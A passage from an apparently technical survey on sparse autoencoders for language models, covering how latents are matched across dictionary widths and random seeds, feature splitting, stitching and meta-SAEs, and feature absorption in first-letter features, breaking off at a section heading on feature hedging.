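Here cov is the covariance of the two strengths over a set of inputs, and σ is the standard deviation of each. Correlation ignores the directions, and its value depends on which texts the researcher runs through the model. Inclusion measures how often one latent fires when another does:

inclusion(i → j) = (inputs on which both fire) / (inputs on which i fires)

Cosine similarity and correlation are symmetric. Swapping i and j gives the same number, so neither can indicate which latent is the parent. They also can't tell a parent and child from two latents that merely overlap. Suppose that in 10,000 tokens a latent for law fires on 400 and a latent for contracts fires on 100 of those, always with strength 1. Their correlation is 0.49. Two latents that fire on 200 tokens each and share 100 of them also have a correlation of 0.49. Inclusion separates the two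 cases. It is 1 from contracts to law and 0.25 from law to contracts, but 0.5 both ways for the overlapping pair. (Bricken and colleagues' masked cosine similarity is close to inclusion, but it keeps the larger of the two values and so loses the order.)

Inclusion is biased towards very frequent latents, since one that fires on 90% of all tokens will fire on about 90% of an unrelated latent's tokens. Dividing inclusion by the coarse latent's overall firing rate reduces this bias. The result is 25 for law as a parent of contracts, but at most 1.1 for the latent that fires on 90% of tokens. Inclusion also doesn't measure how strongly latents fire, so a barely active latent counts as much as a strongly active one.

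Two latents can have similar directions and activations and still seem to differ in meaning. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on astrophysics abstracts with SAEs trained on computer science abstracts. Ten pairs of latents had cosines above 0.95 and an average activation similarity of 0.91, but little overlap in meaning. One pair was labeled "substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "subgraphs and their representations". The scores aren't necessarily wrong. A language model wrote each label from abstracts in one field, so both latents may respond to something general about parts of structures, or just to similar wording.

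### From scores to a map

The nearest-neighbour rule maps each fine latent to the coarse latent with the highest score, so several fine latents can map to the same coarse one. One-to-one rules don't allow this. Peng and colleagues use two such rules, which both start by linking every pair that scores at least some threshold t. Maximum matching then keeps as many links as possible while leaving each latent with at most one. Exclusive matching keeps a link only if neither of its latents has any other link.

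An invented example with five fine latents and three coarse ones shows how much the rules can differ. The entries are cosine similarities.

| Fine latent | music | food | travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| jazz | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| opera | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| recipes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| street food | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| weather | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Without a threshold, the nearest-neighbour rule sends weather to travel, although 0.35 is a poor score. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.82, the three rules give these maps:

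| Rule | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | jazz and opera to music; recipes and street food to food | jazz to music; recipes to food |
| Maximum matching | jazz (or opera) with music; recipes with food; street food with travel | jazz with music; recipes with food |
| Exclusive matching | none | jazz with music; recipes with food |

At a threshold of 0.7, maximum matching pairs street food with travel, even though street food is closer to food, because this leaves food free for recipes. It doesn't determine whether to match jazz or opera, since either choice gives three pairs. Exclusive matching gives no pairs, because every link has a competitor. Raising the threshold to 0.82 reduces the maximum matching from three pairs to two but increases the exclusive matching from none to two. All the rules now give the same pairs, but three of the five fine latents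 have no image.

One-to-one rules work well for testing whether a latent survives in another dictionary, and so for measuring the share of latents that persist across widths, but they trace splitting poorly. Between dictionaries of 4,096 and 131,072 latents, at most one in 32 of the wide dictionary's latents can have a partner. If a latent splits cleanly into three, only one of the three can be matched to it, whatever their scores.

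When features are matched by their firing patterns, the threshold may remove every link between a parent and its children. Even in an ideal split, a child must have about half of the parent's squared activation to pass a threshold of 0.7. If the parent splits evenly into three, no child passes, and the parent seems to have vanished.

The choice of rule matters less when few latents share the same best match. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text and compared them in pairs. Maximum matching on directions matched 26 to 59% of latents, depending on the pair, and exclusive matching matched 25 to 57%. With correlation of activations instead of directions, the range was 22 to 61%. As a baseline, they matched principal components, the perpendicular directions along which each collection's embeddings vary most. At most 15% of these had partners,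 with a median of 1%. All the dictionaries had the same width, so the result doesn't show that the rules would agree when comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one.

### Nearest neighbours among scientific abstracts

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* studies splitting with the nearest-neighbour rule, matching each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the closest direction. Its SAEs take embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts as input. For each field, it mainly compares three TopK dictionaries, with 3,072 latents (k = 16), 6,144 latents (k = 32) and 9,216 latents (k = 64).

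Some latents were recurrent, with nearly the same direction, activations and description at different widths. For example, a latent for O-type stars appears in all three astrophysics dictionaries with cosines above 0.98. Others were novel, meaning that they represented something different from their nearest neighbour and fired on only some of the same abstracts. All three dictionaries have a latent for periodicity, and the largest adds what looks like a split from it, a latent for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth).

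In another group, the nearest-neighbour rule suggests a split that makes no sense. The largest dictionary has latents for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models, which describe the expansion of the universe, and for Lyman break galaxies. Both map to a latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star. The researchers suspect the link comes from the similar abbreviations LTB, LBG and LBV. The smaller dictionaries seem to have no latent for either topic, but the rule still assigns each one a match.

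The paper also checks whether the maps compose. For each latent in the smallest dictionary, it compares the set of latents in the largest that map to that latent directly with the set that map to it through the middle dictionary. The two sets were identical for some latents, but most of these sets contained three latents or fewer. For the rest, the overlap generally ranged from 0 to 0.6. Many latents in the largest dictionary therefore map to different latents in the smallest depending on the route.

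These dictionaries differ in k as well as width, and raising either one made nearest neighbours less similar, so width may not be the only cause of the inconsistency. When k was 16 at all three widths, over 1,100 of the smallest dictionary's 3,072 latents had matches in both larger dictionaries with cosine similarities above 0.95. That number dropped sharply at higher k.

The same paper uses inclusion within a single dictionary to find "feature families", each with a frequent parent and several rarer children. The method links two latents if they fire together on more than 10% of the abstracts on which one of them fires. It keeps the strongest links that form no loops and points each from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. It then removes the parents and repeats the process, for three rounds in all, to find overlapping families.

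In a typical astrophysics family, the parent fired with its children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with each other, roughly as expected if the children divide up a broader topic. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the children overlap much more. The 10% cut-off is also far below what a true parent requires. After the researchers excluded latents whose descriptions predicted their activations poorly, only 23 to 41% of latents belonged to a family.

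### The random seed as a baseline

To tell whether a difference in width explains a poor match between two dictionaries, we need to know how well two dictionaries of the same width match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

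The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

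This test is strict but not arbitrary. The similarities of matched latents fell into a high group and a low group, and 0.7 is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia 160M's activation vectors, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. The one-to-one rule doesn't explain the low shared fraction either, because using nearest neighbours instead left it almost unchanged.

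The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its assigned counterpart under another seed responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

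Agreement depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it rises with longer training and falls with greater width or higher k. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds, but those studies used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

The shared fraction also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same test to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, comparing each one with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK, the shared fraction rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. For ReLU, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million tokens, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long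 before its individual latents become reproducible.

These figures look much better without the cosine threshold. At 50 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart for 83.5% of BatchTopK latents. But latents matched this way can be unrelated. In one ReLU pair with a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematics, code and formatting symbols.

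Shared starting weights can also make measured agreement higher than it would be between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same weights, so their results probably measure the effect of data but not of the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the collection used the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers.

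A more encouraging explanation for the low agreement is that SAEs trained with different seeds represent the same small region of activation space in different ways. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 20 lay in one plane and the other 80 shared no such subspace. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing under another seed. The plane itself was much more stable than the individual directions within it. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the unstable latents in real dictionaries also cluster in reproducible subspaces and contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. Comparing subspaces instead of single latents therefore gives higher agreement, but it doesn't show which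 latents correspond.

### Telling a split from a reshuffle

If only 42% of latents match between two dictionaries of the same width trained with different seeds, the other 58% have no match even though the width hasn't changed. So if 60% of a wide dictionary's latents have no close counterpart in a narrow one, that is poor evidence of splitting, because the change of seed alone could leave almost as many unmatched.

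Several latents can also share a nearest neighbour without being the result of a split. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal width trained with different seeds and found latents whose nearest neighbour in the other dictionary was already matched to a different latent. The same pattern between a narrow and a wide dictionary would look like a split. Claims of splitting therefore need a comparison with dictionaries retrained at both widths, especially because agreement between seeds falls as width increases.

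A convincing split should recur after this retraining. The coarse latent should reappear in most of the narrow dictionaries and the finer latents in most of the wide ones, and inclusion should link them whichever two runs one compares. If the coarse latent reappears but the finer ones change from seed to seed, we can fairly say that the wide dictionary uses more latents for that topic, but not that one particular set of fine latents makes up the parts of the coarse one.

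By this standard, the base64 example is better supported than most. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries were narrow and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, the conditions under which dictionaries trained from different seeds agree most. The three finer latents also covered roughly the same tokens as the original one, and the tokenizer provided an independent reason to separate digits from letters. The eleven San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to judge because their dictionary is far wider than any in these seed comparisons, and a dictionary trained from another seed might divide the same region differently.

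## Swapping and decomposing learned latents

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a July 2024 forum post by Bussmann and Leask, moved latents from one dictionary into another to test whether a small dictionary already captures what a latent from a larger one represents. Similarity scores compare latents but don't test this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which Bussmann and Leask wrote with six co-authors, developed the method further and added a way to break latents into parts.

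Their main experiments used eight ReLU dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, all with the same L1 penalty and with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304. The squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the narrowest to 1.14 in the widest, while the average number of active latents per token rose from 35 to 44. The researchers got similar results with a pair of dictionaries for Pythia-410M and a pair from Gemma Scope.

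### Inserting a latent

An SAE's reconstruction is a bias plus one term per latent, so it is easy to add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The larger SAE's encoder gives the latent's strength on an input, and multiplying the latent's direction by that strength gives the term to add to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. This requires no retraining, and the biases are so similar across widths that exchanging them makes almost no difference.

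Suppose d has length one and r is the part of the activation vector that the small dictionary fails to reconstruct. Inserting the latent changes the squared error by

‖r − a d‖² − ‖r‖² = a² − 2a(r · d)

The error therefore falls if the small dictionary's reconstruction falls short by more than a/2 along d. If the small dictionary already reconstructs the feature well, r · d is close to zero, and inserting the latent counts the feature twice.

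Leask and colleagues call a latent in the larger dictionary novel if it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and a reconstruction latent if it mostly repeats information the smaller dictionary has. One novel latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary fires on "make sure". The closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary concern suggesting or noting, certainty, and security, and their cosine similarities to it are only 0.30 to 0.35. Both dictionaries have higher error when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is inactive, but the increase is 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one.

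Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers classified a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the small dictionary was below a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Bussmann and Leask describe 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, but the formula above gives a reason for it. Suppose an activation lies along d with strength a, and the small dictionary's only relevant latent has cosine c with d. That latent's best reconstruction misses a(1 − c²) along d, which is more than a/2 when c is below about 0.71. Several latents in the small dictionary can also reconstruct d together even if each has a lower cosine with it, which may be why the Gemma Scope threshold had to be lower.

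Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 latents separately into the 768-latent dictionary:

| Highest cosine with a latent in the small dictionary | Lowers error | Raises error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The threshold predicts the effect correctly for 80% of the latents. It works much better for novel latents than for reconstruction latents, almost a third of which still lower the error. Inserting all 657 novel latents together reduces the small dictionary's error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the small dictionary's, so novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement from doubling the width.

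### How many latents are novel

In the table, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, or 43%, are novel. The post also gives a figure of 35% for all the latents in a larger dictionary, but it doesn't specify which dictionaries this comes from, so it could be an average over several pairs. As a share of only the 768 latents added by doubling the width, 657 would be 86%. If novelty meant lowering the error instead of having a low cosine similarity, 909 latents, or 59% of the larger dictionary, would qualify.

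Another experiment in the post checks this over a wider range. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-latent dictionary and went through the wider ones in order, adding each latent whose cosine similarity with every latent already in the hybrid was below 0.7. The resulting hybrid, which they called Frankenstein's SAE, had 40,214 latents. The seven dictionaries up to width 49,152 contain 97,536 latents in total. Excluding the initial 768, about 41% of the latents were therefore novel when considered, so "about two fifths" seems a better summary than "about a third".

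After the researchers retrained its decoder, this hybrid had a lower reconstruction error than the 98,304-latent dictionary. But hybrids use far more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents used about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. A commenter under the post warned that error is misleading without sparsity, and Bussmann and Leask agreed that the hybrids' performance is hard to interpret.

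Another commenter suggested comparing equal-width dictionaries trained from different seeds. In the later paper, Leask and colleagues report that 94% of latents in equal-width dictionaries have a counterpart above 0.7. Only about 6% would therefore count as novel at equal width, which makes the 43% good evidence that width matters here. This baseline may not hold for other SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found much lower agreement between seeds using a stricter test.

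Novel latents are a serious problem for a map from fine to coarse. If the map must send each fine latent to a coarse latent with a similar direction, about two fifths of the latents in a wider dictionary have no match. The small dictionary is incomplete as well as coarse, and regrouping its latents would not produce one for "make sure". A novel latent might still fire only where some broad coarse latent fires, in which case the coarse latent could count as its parent by inclusion. But that parent would not supply the part of the activation that the novel latent reconstructs.

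### Swapping whole clusters

Inserting reconstruction latents duplicates latents already in the small dictionary, so Leask and colleagues remove the similar ones at the same time. To decide which to remove, they link every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. They then swap each connected cluster as a unit.

They use coloured shapes to show why clusters are needed. A small dictionary has six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If colour and shape are perpendicular and equally strong, each combination has a cosine of 0.71 with its colour and with its shape, so all fifteen latents are in one cluster.

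Swapping only "blue" for the three blue combinations would make the reconstruction count a blue square's shape twice, because the input would activate both the new "blue square" latent and the old "square" latent. Swapping all six latents for all nine avoids this. Each coloured shape then needs one active latent instead of two, so the larger dictionary is sparser on these inputs even though it contains no new information about them.

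To move from one GPT-2 dictionary to the next, the researchers first added the novel latents one at a time, which increased the average number of active latents. They then swapped the clusters, which usually reduced it. They repeated these steps to go from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. At each stage they had a working hybrid with its own balance of error and sparsity.

The swaps' effect on reconstruction is less clear. The paper's main text reports that both steps improve reconstruction on average, but its appendix reports that swaps generally increase the error. The post also found that most individual swaps increased the error. A few swaps with large improvements could explain the difference. The order of the steps could too, since some swaps may help only after the novel latents are in place. The swaps clearly reduce the number of active latents, but they don't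 always preserve everything the small latents reconstructed.

Some clusters look like ordinary feature splitting, with one latent in the smaller dictionary linked to several in the larger one. In a reply under the post, one of the researchers described a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary that splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one. The weekday direction is close to the average of the day directions, as a well-behaved projection requires. The researcher's plot also included latents for several days at once, so the larger dictionary doesn't simply have one latent per day.

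In other clusters, one latent in the larger dictionary is linked to several in the smaller one. The threshold probably excludes many such cases. A fine direction can have a cosine above 0.7 with two perpendicular coarse directions only if it lies almost exactly halfway between them, and it can't with three. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally would have a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel. This can't have happened often in the test with 768 and 1,536 latents, because inserting a fully redundant combination raises the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised it.

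### Meta-SAEs

To look for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. They call this a meta-SAE. Its input is the direction dᵢ of one latent instead of an activation vector, and its output is

dᵢ ≈ mᵢ₁u₁ + mᵢ₂u₂ + mᵢ₃u₃ + … + b

where uⱼ is the direction of meta-latent j and mᵢⱼ is its strength for latent i. Most of these strengths are zero. The training data contains no text, only the directions in the dictionary. Because there are far fewer meta-latents than latents, the meta-SAE has to find parts that many latents share.

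The researchers applied a BatchTopK meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, using an average of four meta-latents per latent. In their main example, a latent that fires on Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last presumably because technology companies are located there.

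To test whether a latent's active meta-latents describe it well, the team gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of those meta-latents and asked it to choose the latent's own description from a list of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. This is a fairly easy test because the four alternatives came from random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough. The test would be harder if the alternatives came from similar latents, such as other German scientists for a latent about Einstein.

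The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. In the Einstein example, "famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, and the part of the direction that distinguishes Einstein from him may be in the unexplained 45%. The decomposition is therefore good evidence that fine latents share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of shared parts.

These parts resemble coarse latents. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width, then retrained the meta-SAE's encoder. Its reconstruction got only slightly worse. So we can reasonably describe many fine latents as approximate sums of coarse ones, even though the meta-SAE was not trained on the activations used to train the small dictionary.

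This makes the relation between fine and coarse latents many-to-many. Einstein belongs under scientists, Germany and famous people, and each of those is also part of many other latents. Each latent has four meta-latents on average, so each of the 2,304 meta-latents is active on an average of about 85 latents. A projection that kept only the strongest component would map Einstein to one of these categories and ignore the others. The decomposition also compares only directions. It doesn't show that a coarse latent for Germany fires when the text mentions Einstein, which it would have to do to be a parent in the sense of inclusion.

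### The argument against a canonical width

Leask and colleagues use these results to argue against the hope that a sufficiently wide dictionary would contain the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A canonical dictionary must be complete, but narrow dictionaries lack information that novel latents in wider ones provide.
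2. It must also be atomic, but latents in a wide dictionary often break down into interpretable parts.
3. Sparse training causes this, because it rewards single latents for common combinations.
4. Increasing the width therefore makes a dictionary more complete but also adds combinations, so no width is likely to be canonical.

This argument relies little on uniqueness, and the 94% agreement between their own dictionaries of equal width would be weak evidence against uniqueness. The main evidence against it comes from the studies of random seeds. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, links those studies to this argument by treating the meta-SAE result as a sign that the choice of latents is somewhat arbitrary. If several combinations give a similar loss, different runs can settle on different ones.

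The evidence for incompleteness strongly supports the claim that narrow dictionaries reconstruct some inputs badly, but it is weaker evidence that particular features are missing. A commenter on the stitching post argued that a single-layer encoder is too simple to find the best sparse combination of directions. Some of the small dictionary's error may therefore come from the encoder assigning the wrong strengths to directions the dictionary already has, and an inserted latent could lower the error by compensating for those wrong strengths.

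A novel latent may also represent part of a feature that the small dictionary covers elsewhere. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that SAEs trained on points around a circle can reduce their loss by dividing the circle among more and more latents. Two latents 60 degrees apart on the circle have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so one would count as novel relative to the other under the 0.7 threshold. It is unclear how much of the growth of real dictionaries comes from this.

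Atomicity is more open to disagreement. If a model has separate features for full stops in different contexts, as Bricken and colleagues suggested, a meta-SAE could find the component they share even if each feature were a unit of the model's computation. Decomposing a direction into parts therefore does not by itself show that the model uses those parts separately.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts the general problem but grants that a latent for Einstein may still be useful. Someone studying what a model knows about Einstein would probably want that latent, while someone studying how it represents nationality would want its parts. This supports Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a width for the task, but it also means that whether a latent counts as atomic depends partly on the research question.

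How easily latents decompose also depends on the training method. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies meta-SAEs to ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries and to Matryoshka dictionaries, which contain smaller dictionaries trained to work on their own. At the largest width, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. As width increased, the BatchTopK latents became less atomic, sharing more structure with each other, while the amount of structure shared by the Matryoshka latents changed little.

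Levinson instead trains the SAE and meta-SAE together, adding a penalty to the SAE's loss:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of latent i's direction. The penalty is close to 1 when the reconstruction is accurate and falls toward 0 as it gets worse, at a rate set by σ². The two networks take turns training, so the SAE moves its directions away from combinations that the meta-SAE has learned, and the meta-SAE then adapts.

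In a dictionary of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' on-off firing by 7.5% compared with an ordinary SAE. That baseline had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, and the reduction compared with them would be only about 2%. A language model using the latents' descriptions was also slightly better at distinguishing real from altered examples, with its score rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty made the firing correlation worse, perhaps because it forced apart latents that should share a direction.

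Levinson's examples also show that "more atomic" latents can be finer rather than coarser. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the SAE with the penalty had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". This separation is sensible, but it is quite different from replacing an "Einstein" latent with broader ones for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

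Even if one accepts every premise, the conclusion generalises from a limited range, and the evidence against the widths tested is stronger than the evidence against every possible dictionary. In the paper, Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Peng and colleagues found that parents can disappear at a medium width and return at a larger one, which is a reason not to assume that the trend continues indefinitely.

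The practical case for trying several widths depends less on these questions. One commenter on the stitching post pointed out that the same dictionary can split some features too finely and miss others because they are too rare. Leask and colleagues tested how well a single latent could predict known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, across eight datasets. The effect of width varied between datasets, with no simple pattern.

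They also measured whether removing the latents tied to one category would harm a classifier for that category while leaving the others intact. Scores tended to fall as dictionaries grew, though not at every step. This result now deserves less weight because Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the metric, Targeted Probe Perturbation, failed several reliability checks at its standard settings. Chanin advised against using it to evaluate SAEs.

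## Coarse latents with gaps or mixtures: absorption and hedging

A latent that seems to represent a broad feature may not do so, although we have assumed so far that it does. It can fail to activate on some inputs that have the feature, if the dictionary is wide, or its direction can include parts of other features, if the dictionary is narrow.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a coarse latent with a gap. The latent, number 6510, is from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but on "short", latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction includes a small part of the direction for "starts with S". The researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrow latent supplies the broad feature's direction on its own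 tokens. Someone who looked only at the tokens that activate latent 6510 would see words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect a gap.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, with f₁ the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". Since "short" starts with S, f₂ never occurs without f₁. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with two latents and no biases, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent latent has encoder row f₁ − δf₂ and decoder column f₁. The child latent has encoder row f₂ and decoder column f₂ + δf₁.

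| Input | Parent latent's strength | Child latent's strength | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total strength on the second input is 2 − δ. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the parent latent does not activate when the child feature is present.

In this derivation, the child's decoder column grows longer as δ increases, whereas SAE training normally holds columns to length one. Rescaling the column to length one makes the saving smaller but doesn't remove it. The total strength on the second input becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41.

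Shi and colleagues point out that the argument covers only one family of SAEs, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. Dorrell gives a more general condition, that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another one does. This condition rules out every member of the family except δ = 1.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still learned the two unrelated features perfectly.

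Absorption can also be partial. In another run, the parent feature's strength varied slightly from input to input. The child latent can only add the two features in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent still fired weakly to supply the rest of the parent feature. With both features at strength 1, the child latent's strength was 1.27 and the parent latent's was 0.22. When the parent feature's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent latent switched off completely. Absorption was also weaker when the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time. In that case, the child feature's presence reduced the parent latent's strength from 1.00 to 0.67.

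BatchTopK SAEs also show absorption, although they have no L1 penalty. Their limit on the number of active latents has a similar effect, because turning off the parent latent makes room for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error.

### First letters as a test

Looking for absorption in language models requires a broad feature whose correct inputs are known. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples and then asked for the first letter of a word such as "dog", which the model usually answers correctly. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is the activation vector at the word's token. They used the probes as ground truth and tested them on tokens held out from training.

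Most of the experiments used the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The team also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the letter's tokens on which it fires). No dictionary matched the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and the reverse in dictionaries with many. Latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81, so it is a good detector of S despite its gaps.

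To test whether latent 1085 supplies the missing information on "short", the team ablated each latent in turn by setting its strength to zero. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the probe. These results are strong evidence of absorption in this case.

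The absorbed part is small relative to the whole latent. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount in the probe's direction.

Gaps like this one may also limit attempts to control the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the predicted letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on one for another letter. With the best dictionaries, predictions changed substantially on average, but they changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Narrower dictionaries worked better.

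### Separating absorption from splitting

A latent with low recall may be one half of a sensible split. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital "L". Each covers only one case of the letter, so its gap is not arbitrary.

Chanin and colleagues separate the two cases by training probes on only the best k latents, for k from 1 to 15. For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, every extra latent added less than 0.01. They count a latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

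They then look for tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the split latents are silent. Such a token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect meets two conditions:

- Its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
- Its ablation effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens as beginning with S, the split latents miss 300 of them, and 120 of those meet both conditions. The absorption rate is then 12%, and the other 180 misses remain unexplained, so low recall is not a measure of absorption.

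### How absorption varies with width and sparsity

The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 35%. Chanin and colleagues saw no clear pattern by layer and also found absorption in the Qwen and Llama SAEs.

SAEBench, a benchmark covering more than 200 dictionaries, gives similar results with a modified version of the metric. Shi and colleagues report that absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents for every type of SAE except Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is designed partly to prevent it. The benchmark evaluated each dictionary only once, and Chanin's later audit of its metrics did not test the absorption metric.

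The trend may not continue at all widths. Peng and colleagues recovered every level of their hierarchies best at one of the two largest widths they tried, about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. But they studied embeddings of whole texts, and their theory predicts the return of parents only if the limit on active latents suits the data.

The original metric probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents absorb a feature together or the parent latent still fires weakly. It also stops working around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. The researchers expect absorption to continue in later layers.

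Other limitations could make the estimate too high or too low. The team set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and Shi and colleagues note that no one has estimated how often the metric reports absorption where there is none. The measured rates also cover only spelling. First-letter features have very many children, since every word has a first letter, so absorption may be more or less common for other features.

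### Feature hedging

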